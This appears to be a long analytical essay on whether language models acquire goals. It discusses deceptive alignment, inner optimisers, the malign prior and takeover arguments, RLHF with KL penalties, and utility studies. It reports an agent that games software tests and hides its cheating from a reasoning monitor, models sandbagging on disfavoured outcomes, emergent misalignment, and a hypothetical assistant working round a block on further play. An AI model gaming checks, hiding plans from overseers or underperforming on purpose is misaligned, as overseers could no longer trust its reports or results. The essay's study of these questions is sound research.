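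Cohen and Hutter point out that predicting the next action is a very short-term goal, and that seizing resources helps mainly with long-term ones. Their main reply is about what this part of the system would learn about the effects of its decisions. The simpler account is that its decisions affect only the computation that leads to the forecast, while a more complicated one adds effects on the outside world through the computer that runs the program.

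Both accounts may describe the Earth in detail, because the system has to predict people who live there. But the more complicated account also has to describe how different decisions would change the Earth, which nothing in the system's experience has required. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect the system to learn the simpler account, which gives it no reason to act on the world.

This reply is convincing for a model that learns from a fixed record. It is weaker if people act on the model's output and developers train it on the results, as with the forecasts of bank failures, because the model's decisions then have visible effects outside the computer.

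Yudkowsky made a related argument in 2023. If a system can simulate a human working out how to reach some end, then the ability to do that reasoning exists somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that the reasoning will do anything by itself. A planning procedure takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of their effects, and outputs a plan. Their example is a plan to manufacture computers by sending emails and using a bank account. If a network computes this plan to predict what a businessman will do, the plan exists only as numbers in the computer's memory, and no emails go out.

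They add that a predictor has to reproduce human reasoning, which is fairly good but a bit lazy. A villain in a novel does not consider every possible use of all the resources in the universe, so a model that did so on his behalf would predict him badly.

### How an inner optimiser might still arise

Training scores a predictor's output at every token, which is porby's main reason for thinking that prediction leaves little room for hidden aims. But porby also tries to make the best case for the opposite view in *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*.

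In this story, a component deep inside the network affects the output only after several internal steps. Its situation resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, so it could learn to take intermediate steps towards later goals, and some of those goals could be wrong. Training would keep the component because it did well on the predictions it handled, and as it became more capable, it would take over other predictions in the same way. It could then pursue its own aims on unfamiliar text, where its behaviour had never been tested in training.

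porby thinks this path is difficult because it depends on several assumptions:

- The optimiser must beat other ways of making the same predictions, including optimisers without the wrong aim.
- A single run of the network must leave enough room to learn a kind of planning that reaches beyond that run.
- The optimiser must keep its wrong aim from early in training while already being capable enough to hide it.
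- The additional complexity must be small enough for training to come across it by accident.

Checking every token protects well against large and frequent distortions but poorly against rare ones. Suppose a component raises a forecast from 20 to 25 per cent when 20 per cent is correct. This adds 0.007 nats to the expected loss at that token. If the component does this at only one token in a million, the average loss rises by about 0.000000007 nats per token, which no developer would notice.

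This does not make the distortion likely, because training doesn't reward it either. Large networks have many harmless quirks in rare situations. Anyone who expects these quirks to serve a hidden goal has to explain why they would all favor the same outcome.

### Behaving well until training ends

One explanation is that the component imitates people during training to avoid being changed. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019 and called it deceptive alignment. The component has a goal about the outside world and knows that bad predictions would lead training to change that goal. It therefore predicts well and waits to pursue the goal until people start using the model.

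Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples concern reinforcement learning, not imitation, so they construct a version for imitators before answering it. They argue that the component would need several beliefs that are useless for prediction: that the world continues after the next parameter update, that the later network will still be "itself", and that its outputs will one day affect people. A planner can choose actions well without a theory of what it is.

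Today's models have access to some of this information, because their training text includes descriptions of how developers train language models. Describing such training correctly in an article lowers the loss, but having a component that applies the description to itself does not.

Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the deceptive component could protect itself. A deceptive model would still need a part that computes what a human would do. During training, the deceptive component could be useful only by letting that part's answer through every time. They compare the component to a monarch who has great power but must never use it, a job that requires no ability. Training should therefore tend to replace the component with something that always lets the answer through, or use its parameters for something more useful.

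The argument is good, but Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that it isn't conclusive and that it depends on the design of the network. If the component never changes any forecast, log loss alone exerts no pressure to remove it, so the pressure has to come from elsewhere, such as competition for the network's limited capacity. The argument becomes more complicated if the deceptive component shares parameters with the part that imitates people, though Cohen and Hutter expect the deception to degrade even then.

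### The universal predictor

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how hidden agents could influence even an ideal predictor that isn't trained by gradual adjustment. This universal predictor, also called Solomonoff induction, considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and predicts the next item by a weighted vote. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. After a long series of alternating zeros and ones, for example, most of the weight goes to short programs that continue the alternation. Nobody can build this predictor exactly, because no computer can work out what every possible program will do.

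If an n-bit program correctly describes the source of the data, the universal predictor's total expected log loss over the entire future will exceed that program's by at most n × ln 2 nats. For a 1,000-bit program, that is about 693 nats.

Christiano argues that some of the short programs will contain agents. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* points out that a universe with simple laws, such as Conway's Game of Life, can have a very short description, and that agents with preferences probably appear in some such universes. One of their civilisations might realise that somebody elsewhere could be using a universal predictor to make important decisions. It could then make its universe output the same data the predictor receives. The program for that universe would keep its weight as long as the data matched. At a crucial moment, the civilisation would output something false that led the predictor's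 users to do what it wanted.

This matters only if the civilisation's program is about as short as a program that models the real source of the data. Christiano thinks it could be, because the second program also has to be quite long. If the data come from a camera, for instance, that program has to specify the laws of our universe and which camera recorded the data, on which planet and at what time.

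Suppose the honest program is 1,000 bits long and the civilisation's program is 1,003. The civilisation's program then has one-eighth of the honest program's weight, so if only these two are left, it gets about 11 per cent of the vote. When it finally outputs something false, the predictor will give the false outcome a probability of about 11 per cent. This adds only 0.12 nats to the loss, far below the guaranteed limit of 693. The guarantee limits the total size of the errors, but it doesn't prevent one from happening at the worst possible time.

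If the civilisation's program instead has 1,030 bits, it gets about a billionth of the total weight. The argument therefore depends on a difference of a few dozen bits between two lengths that nobody knows how to calculate.

### Whether the agents would get enough weight

Cohen and Hutter think the civilisation's program would be too long. The civilisation also has to pick out the right camera to reproduce our data, so the length of that description affects both programs equally. Christiano supposes that the civilisation would choose at random among important worlds where a false prediction could be exploited, but then a program that samples directly from those worlds, without first simulating a civilisation, should be shorter. Cohen and Hutter add that if the longer story were the simpler explanation, we should also believe that a demon has been feeding us our experiences.

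The LessWrong essay *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* finds the argument harder to dismiss. Its author had also thought that both programs would have to specify the same planet. But the universal predictor does not take into account that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. It therefore does not expect its data to come from near a decision-maker rather than from inside a star. A civilisation that only wants to influence decision-makers would look for places near them, so its program needs almost no extra information to specify part of the camera's location.

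The author concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but makes demanding assumptions about the civilisation. Its universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and provide enormous computing power, and its members must care about influencing other universes. The author guesses that the universal predictor probably isn't malign "in practice".

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* also objects that the universal predictor is uncomputable, so beings inside a computer program cannot run it or simulate anyone who does. A reply to that post argues that the beings only need to understand the predictor well enough to influence it. The reply accepts that they would have to use a more efficient method than running the predictor, and they could do so because algorithms for the same task often differ greatly in efficiency.

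According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks his argument is possibly but not probably correct for the AI systems people will actually build. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, which isn't nearly enough to simulate the history of a universe. Its training also adjusts one network instead of weighing every program. The argument is therefore poor evidence that a language model contains an agent, but it is better evidence that a guarantee of accuracy would not by itself rule one out.

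### Imitating people who have never taken over the world

Cohen and Hutter's positive argument is much simpler than their replies. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. Taking over the world and letting everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of people, so an advanced imitator, which should imitate people well, should be unlikely to do it.

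That no human has ruled the world is weaker evidence than this suggests. Nobody has ever been able to take over the world, so we have no record of what people would do if they could. The argument is stronger for text, because no writer in the training data had a plan that would work, and a model that produced one would be predicting those writers badly.

David Krueger suggested in 2019 that acting optimally might be easier to learn than acting like people. "Win the game" is a shorter description than "play like someone who wants to win but often misses forks", so an imitator that saw mostly competent people might learn the shorter one. Cohen and Hutter reply that the two fit the data differently, so log loss would penalise the shorter description, just as it penalises a forecast that overrates a chess player's skill. Even very careful human work also looks nothing like a machine seizing all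 available resources to ensure success.

They allow for one exception, a data set in which every action is optimal, but doubt that anyone could assemble it from human behaviour, because people usually can't tell which actions are optimal. Leela's chess games come close to being such a data set, but they contain no examples of seizing power outside the game.

The remaining argument comes from a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen. In it, a model decides that the text it is writing is the origin story of a superintelligent AI, predicts that such a story ends in catastrophe, and therefore causes one. Cohen and Hutter think this won't happen unless someone deliberately prompts it. Even then, a human author doesn't know how to take over the real world, so the model's story would describe a takeover in general terms, and connecting its hero to the internet would achieve nothing.

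This argument holds well for a model that accurately continues a novel, because the hero can be only as clever as the author makes him. It is weaker if the prompt is a news report stating that the plan succeeded. As in the three-card game, asking for a winner can produce better play than anyone in the data achieved. The resulting plan might still be poor, for the reasons that made the simulated card player open with a heart, but we can no longer assume that the author's ability limits it.

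Cohen and Hutter restrict their conclusion to imitators. They consider agents trained to plan over long periods a serious danger, and they wrote their paper partly so that regulators could treat the two differently.

### Planning inside language models

Researchers can now look for some kinds of planning directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chat model from Anthropic, completes a rhyming couplet. The model followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one that ended in "rabbit".

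The researchers found that internal features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were already active at the end of the opening line, before the model had started the next one. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green", although this doesn't rhyme. The features therefore affected how the model composed the whole line, not just its last word.

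*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, wrote the same kind of couplet without choosing the rhyme in advance. It planned ahead when writing some short programs but not others. Training it to follow instructions refined planning already present in the base model, which suggests that prediction training is enough to produce this kind of planning.

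That is what we should expect, because people plan their rhymes. Suppose that 60 per cent of poets would end the line with "rabbit" and 40 per cent with "habit". Those heading for "rabbit" use the word "starving" half the time, and the others use it 5 per cent of the time. The correct forecast for "starving" is then

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32

A network can calculate this by first representing the likely endings, then working backwards. If the program samples "starving", the probability of "rabbit" rises to 0.3 / 0.32, or 94 per cent. The network has predicted a poet's plan, which at this scale may be the same as having one, and the sampling loop has carried out the plan.

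The experiment is good evidence against the view that language models only ever compute the next word. It also supports the early steps of the argument for inner optimisers, since the network represents several options and one of them shapes what comes next. But the aim of finishing a couplet comes from the prompt and no longer matters once the line is complete. The features for forks and pins that Monroe and colleagues (2026) found in the chess model Maia-3 are similarly tied to the position on the board.

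While a model writes a text, it can reuse its internal activations from earlier tokens, so a plan can persist to the end of that text. Only the model's parameters carry over to an unrelated text. A goal that lasted from one text to the next would therefore have to be stored in the parameters, and it would have to influence texts whose characters did not share it.

To find a lasting goal in a network, researchers could look for a feature that pushes poems, invoices and chess games towards the same result, even when this makes the predictions worse. The couplet experiments were not designed to detect such a feature, so they are not evidence that lasting goals are absent. They do show that a network can plan several words ahead without a lasting goal.

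## Chat assistants and agents trained by reward: whose goals are they?

A base model learns from text that already exists, so its predictions cannot change the text that follows. But most people use assistants and agents that developers have trained further by reward, and during that training the model writes the text itself.

### What changes when the model writes the text

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model samples complete answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. For agents that write software or operate a computer, the score often depends on the result, such as whether a program passes its tests.

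A token can therefore become more likely because of what followed it. If answers that begin with "yes" tend to score well, "yes" becomes more likely even if few writers would have used it. Instrumental behaviour can now increase reward, so the main argument that training does not favour it no longer applies.

But a model trained this way need not have a goal. A network can learn the winning moves without acquiring the goal of winning, as the retrained player in the three-card game did.

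### Reward with a penalty

Training a model only to maximise reward would ruin it as a simulator. If one answer scores higher than all others, the model maximises reward by giving that answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because the objective doesn't reward variety.

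Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. If π₀(x) is the probability that the base model gives to a complete text x, and π(x) is the probability after reward training, the objective is

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E[r(x)] is the average reward of texts sampled from the trained model. KL is the divergence Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π₀(x)), and β sets how much the penalty counts. The objective is highest when

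π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which gives J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the divergence depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*.

Suppose a user asks for a story about a gambler. In the base model's stories, he loses everything 70 per cent of the time, breaks even 20 per cent of the time and wins 10 per cent of the time. The human raters like happy endings, so these outcomes get rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

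| Model | Loses everything | Breaks even | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Best model with β = 4 | 62.4% | 22.9% | 14.7% |
| Best model with β = 1 | 35.3% | 27.4% | 37.3% |
| Best model with β = 0.25 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 96.2% |
| Best model with no penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With β = 1, a model whose gambler always wins gets an average reward of 2 minus a penalty of ln 10 (about 2.30), for a total of −0.30. The base model's total is 0.40, and the best possible total is 0.68.

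### When reward training is the same as conditioning

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' theorem, with the base model supplying the prior probabilities and exp(r(x)/β) serving as the evidence. Korbak and colleagues conclude that penalised reward training approximates a Bayesian update of the base model, and that it does so because of the penalty.

The match is clearest when the reward only separates acceptable texts from unacceptable ones. If a developer wants a chatbot that never swears, the ideal target gives texts with swear words a probability of zero and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. This is conditioning, and sampling from the base model and discarding every text that contains a swear word would give the same result. If we exclude the texts in which the gambler is ruined, he breaks even in two-thirds of those that remain and wins in the rest.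 A model trained to this target is still a simulator, but of a narrower set of texts.

The equivalence applies to almost any trained model. If the model writes only texts the base model could have written, we can define the reward as β ln(π(x)/π₀(x)), which makes the trained model an exact Bayesian update of the base model. This is close to Shah's construction of a utility function for any behaviour. Describing a model as a conditioned simulator is therefore informative only if we can state the evidence more simply than by listing what the model does.

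The equivalence also allows the model to move far from ordinary human writing. Suppose the base model would produce a certain text once in a billion samples. If that text has a reward of 25β and all other texts have a reward of zero, the best model produces it 98.6 per cent of the time.

Luck creates another difference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence for an agent's whole trajectory, from its first step to its last. If part of the trajectory comes from the outside world, the formula also makes good luck more likely, which no agent can do. In the three-card game, a predictor asked for a winner opens with a diamond one time in three. A player trained by penalised reward on the same cards would open with a diamond 66 per cent of the time with β = 0.25, and 97 per cent with β = 0.1. Its training depends on the average reward after each choice, so occasional luck with a heart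 does not mislead it.

### How practice differs from the formula

Real training stops well short of the best distribution, which a network of the given design may be unable to represent. Korbak and colleagues also mention that in one set of RLHF experiments, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the starting model, a pattern their account does not explain.

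The penalty may matter less than the theory suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. With the penalty, the model can score higher on the reward model for the same distance, but its answers are no better by the standard the reward model was meant to measure.

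That gap exists because the reward model only estimates what people want, and people disagree about that. In two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed 68 and 72 per cent of the time. A model trained hard against such an estimate can learn to give answers that score well for the wrong reasons. No writer in the original data was trying to please a reward model, so this is one way training can add behaviour that the base model hardly ever depicts.

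### Choices that fit a utility function

If post-training can create goals, we might look for them by asking models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025), using 23 chat models and 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times in each order to estimate how often the model chose each option.

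They then fitted a utility function that allows for inconsistent answers. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the model should choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the difference is 0.6 and so is the denominator. The predicted probability is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent.

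The researchers used 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes to fit 1,000 numbers, then tested the result on pairs they had held back. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred option 92.0 per cent of the time. For a program that answered at random, the same procedure was right 50.3 per cent of the time. The fitted utilities therefore capture a real pattern in GPT-4o's choices, unlike a utility function made up afterwards to match a robot's twitching.

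The fit improved with scale. More capable models had fewer circular preferences, and in the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triads were circular. The more capable models' preferences between gambles also matched the expected utilities of the possible outcomes more closely. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense.

A simulator could produce the same trend. Almost any person would rather have $5,000 than a coffee mug, and a small model that gets this wrong may have misread the question. A larger model that depicts one fairly sensible person more accurately will give more consistent answers. We would therefore expect coherence to grow with model size whether the preferences belong to the model or to the person it depicts.

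In one of the study's checks, the researchers told a model that it was a particular American politician and repeated the questions. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. A single sentence in the prompt was enough to produce a different utility function from the same parameters. In these cases the fitted utilities clearly belong to the character, and when the prompt names nobody, the obvious candidate for that character is the assistant.

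Mazeika and colleagues also found that models from different companies had increasingly similar utilities as they became more capable, and suspect that overlapping training data causes this. This is compatible with either view, since the companies may have trained similar assistants. To find preferences that belong to the model, researchers would have to fit utilities for many characters and look for a bias that appears in all of them but not in the people they are based on. Mazeika and colleagues found internal activations that predict the fitted utilities, but a model that simulates a politician also has to represent that politician's preferences internally.

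### How much the question contributes

The ranking stayed much the same when the questions were presented differently. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, placed them in the middle of long programming tasks and relabelled the options. In GPT-4o and its smaller version, the resulting utilities were highly correlated with the original ones.

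High correlations are less reassuring about the study's most striking claim, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The researchers did not observe such a trade. They fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utilities of saving N people in each country, and worked out which numbers of people would have equal utility. If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate is

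N₁/N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁)/a)

Suppose the gap between b₂ and b₁ is 0.46. The exchange rate is then about 3 to 1 if the slope is 0.4 and about 10 to 1 if it is 0.2. A model whose answers depend only weakly on the number of people will therefore seem to have an extreme bias between countries, even if the bias in its individual answers is small.

The question is also ambiguous, because it presents the two options as facts to learn, not rescues the model could carry out. Learning that 500 people in a country have recovered from a terminal illness also tells you that 500 people there had one, so a model might prefer one piece of news without valuing one group's lives more. The researchers acknowledge that their questions don't set a common starting point, so each model can assume its own, though they report little distortion in practice.

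Forcing a choice can also make a weak leaning look like a firm preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o consistently valued lives in different countries equally when the scale had a neutral midpoint, but its answers formed a hierarchy when the midpoint was removed. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar problem across 24 models. When allowed to answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on circumstances, the models did so in 48 to 100 per cent of the comparisons that asked for their stated preferences.

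Mazeika and colleagues have a partial answer. When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it always chose "A", whichever option came first, but when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000 it chose by content. They argue that always answering "A" expresses indifference. Averaging over both orders turns it into a 50:50 preference, and this made the utilities fit better. That deals with real ties, but not with GPT-4o's answers about countries, where it favoured some lives when pressed to choose and called them equal when it was able to, as a person might. The hierarchy therefore depends partly on the test, and we should not expect it to predict what the assistant does when it can refuse, ask a question or treat everybody alike.

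### Choosing an outcome and working for it

A goal should affect more than answers to a questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. But naming a painting to save from a hypothetical fire is still a stated preference.

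Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a more demanding test on seven newer models. They first fitted utilities by the same method, and these predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked this outcome highly in half of the prompts and low in the other half. Three other language models compared entries from the two kinds of prompt without knowing which outcomes would be funded.

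| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to do well against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models' own preferences made no detectable difference. The uncertainty range for the high-ranked outcomes is 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. A plea to do well had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28, so the judges could detect better work.

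This is good evidence against the idea that the fitted utilities act as general motives, but it doesn't show that the assistant has no preferences. A translator who would rather support a hospital than a golf club may translate equally well for both, because doing the job properly is part of being a translator. The effect of the "world-class" prompt is consistent with this, since the prompt changes the character and not the reward.

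The harmful outcomes are more surprising. Nobody told the models to do worse work, and Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals before the comparison, yet the remaining entries were worse. The effect was largest for grant abstracts, where the entry with the harmful outcome won only 29.9 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman say this looks like sandbagging, which means deliberately doing less than one's best. The assistants' output therefore favoured a result that their instructions didn't mention, at the expense of their assigned task. But the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so a half-suppressed refusal could also lower the quality without any plan to lose.

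Training by results has produced clearer cases. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe an agent that learned to pass software tests without doing the work the tests were meant to check. When they penalised it for mentioning such plans in its written reasoning, it often avoided the penalty by cheating without mentioning its plans. This is hard to explain as an accurate depiction of programmers, since most of them try to fix the program. We would expect it if reward had strengthened whatever led to a passing score. It is weaker evidence that the agent has a goal that lasts outside such tasks.

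### Wrong goals and inconsistent errors

A capable agent with a wrong goal should make mistakes that tend in one direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving models the same task repeatedly and dividing their errors into bias, the part that is the same in every run, and variance, the part that changes.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model answers 13 every time, and another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9. The first model's error is all bias, as it might be if the model were aiming at something else. The second model's error is all variance, because its answers average 10. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 per cent for the first model and 100 per cent for the second.

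They found that errors became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning or acting. The effect of model size differed between experiments, but larger models were more incoherent in several. They therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This need not contradict *Utility Engineering*, because the two studies measured different things. A model may rank kayaks and coffee mugs consistently when it answers with a single letter and still lose track of a task that takes hundreds of steps. Incoherence is also measured as variance's share of total error, so it can rise while a model improves. If the squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and the variance from 3 to 1, total error falls from 12 to 2, but incoherence rises from 25 to 50 per cent.

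An agent's answers can vary even when its goal stays the same. If it is pursuing a high score, for example, it may cheat in a different way each time. An accurate simulator of an erratic person should also be erratic. If half of the runs depict a cautious trader and half a reckless one, the results will vary even if each trader acts sensibly by his own standards. To distinguish these cases, we need to know what the failures have in common as well as how much they differ.

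### Where the goals might lie

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds propose treating an assistant as a character the model plays. They compare it to a game of twenty questions in which the assistant claims to have thought of an object, but the model need not have settled on one. If the user asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. A character's aims can be unsettled in the same way, as David's were. Shanahan and colleagues still warn that a model playing a character that fights for its survival, with access to email and a bank account, could do as much damage as somebody who really wants to survive.

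The assistant is more stable in the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. In their account, a base model learns to depict many characters, and post-training selects one and refines it. This explains why training on a narrow task can have broad effects. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to give users insecure code without warning them. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. It did not do this when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class. The code was the same, but only giving it without warning to users who had not asked for it is evidence that the assistant is the kind of character who harms people.

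Others think that reward training reverses the relation between simulator and agent. A base model contains a simulator that produces agents, but after enough training that rewards results, the network may become an agent that uses its simulator to predict what will succeed. A model that predicts grandmasters' moves differs in a similar way from AlphaZero, which plays to win.

| Where the goals lie | If the prompt changes | If the persona changes | If more is at stake |
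|---|---|---|---|
| In whatever role the text sets up | Goals change easily | The new character's goals replace the old ones | The character behaves as it would in a scene of that kind |
| In the assistant that post-training selected | Goals mostly stay the same | Goals change, and return when the assistant does | The assistant acts according to its character |
| In an agent that uses the simulator | The agent pursues the same result | The tone changes but the result does not | The agent departs from its role where that pays |

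Each row fits some of the evidence. A single sentence changed the politicians' utilities, as role play predicts. The broad effects of insecure code support persona selection. The agent that hid its plans to cheat fits the third row better, at least for the kind of task it had trained on. Different accounts can also be true of the same network at different stages of training. A little training by reward may only make one character more likely than the others, as a large β does in the gambler's story, while a lot may produce behaviour that no character in the data showed.

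The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a way to decide between them without first finding a goal inside the network. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argues that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them. This is close to Fernandez's criterion for goals. On Dennett's view, we attribute the goal that still predicts the system's behaviour after we change something. The assumption that GPT-4o values lives in Japan more highly predicts its forced choices but fails once we add a neutral option. The assumption that the assistant wants its favourite causes to get money fails to predict how well it writes. The assumption that the agent wants the tests to pass still predicts its behaviour after it is penalised for saying so.

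The standard has a weakness with simulators, because several attributions of goals can work at once. We can predict what David does by assuming he wants Linda's job, and we can predict that the story will include a character like David by assuming the assistant wants to write a good story. The two assumptions are compatible because they are about different agents, but it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for the other.

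### A gambler who loses everything

Suppose an assistant writes a story about a gambler who has £100 and owes £200 by morning. He can bet only on red, at a roulette wheel where 18 of the 37 pockets are red. He bets the whole £100 and loses it when the ball lands on black. Someone here seems to want to win, and the question is who that is.

The gambler's loss is not evidence of bad judgement. Staking everything at once gave him a 48.6 per cent chance of reaching £200. If he had bet £1 at a time until he reached £200 or ran out, his chance would have been 1/(1 + (19/18)¹⁰⁰), or about 0.4 per cent. His bet was the best available, even though it looks reckless, and he is hapless only because he was unlucky.

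We can test whether he wants the £200 or only the thrill by changing his circumstances and sampling the story again. If he starts with £150, he should bet £50 and keep £100 for another attempt, which gives him a 74 per cent chance of reaching £200. A man who has come for the excitement might stake all £150. If the character adjusts his bets to what he still needs, the wish to reach £200 is his. A gambler who bets £1 at a time because he thinks it is safer still wants to win, but misunderstands the odds. We could then see that he wants to win from what he does after each loss, such as pawning his watch to carry on.

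Now suppose that the gambler wins in 37 out of 100 of the assistant's stories, compared with 10 out of 100 of the base model's. Training has changed how often gamblers win, but the assistant need not want them to, since raters who liked happy endings would have produced the same change. To test this, we could ask for the same story with the casino's owner as the hero, and say that he will go bankrupt if the gambler wins. If the gambler then wins in only 5 stories out of 100, the assistant favours heroes, whereas if he still wins in 37, it favours gamblers, or perhaps anyone who is betting.

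To test whether the assistant itself wants to win, we need to give it something it can win. We could have it play a card game under its own name and tell it to stop after ten rounds. If it stops when told, however well it is doing, a wish to follow instructions explains its behaviour better than a wish to win. If it plays on, and looks for a way round when the program blocks the eleventh round, it is pursuing a win beyond its instructions. We should then replace the assistant with another persona, such as a bored accountant who dislikes games. If the new persona stops after ten rounds, the wish to win belonged to the assistant.

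If the goals persist under a new persona, they may belong to the model, but the new persona may also be the old one in disguise. Testing the model on text with no assistant in it, such as a casino's plain record of bets and results, would help. The correct forecast for red is 48.6 per cent, whoever has bet on it. A model that raised this to 60 per cent whenever somebody had bet on red would add about 0.026 nats to its expected loss on each spin, and that bias couldn't be attributed to a character.

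Even this could be a habit learned from fiction, where a bet on red is more likely to matter to the plot. But if the same model also exaggerated the chances of lottery tickets and racehorses, and began misreporting the results when an instruction stopped it from exaggerating in its forecasts, that would be evidence that it wanted somebody to win.
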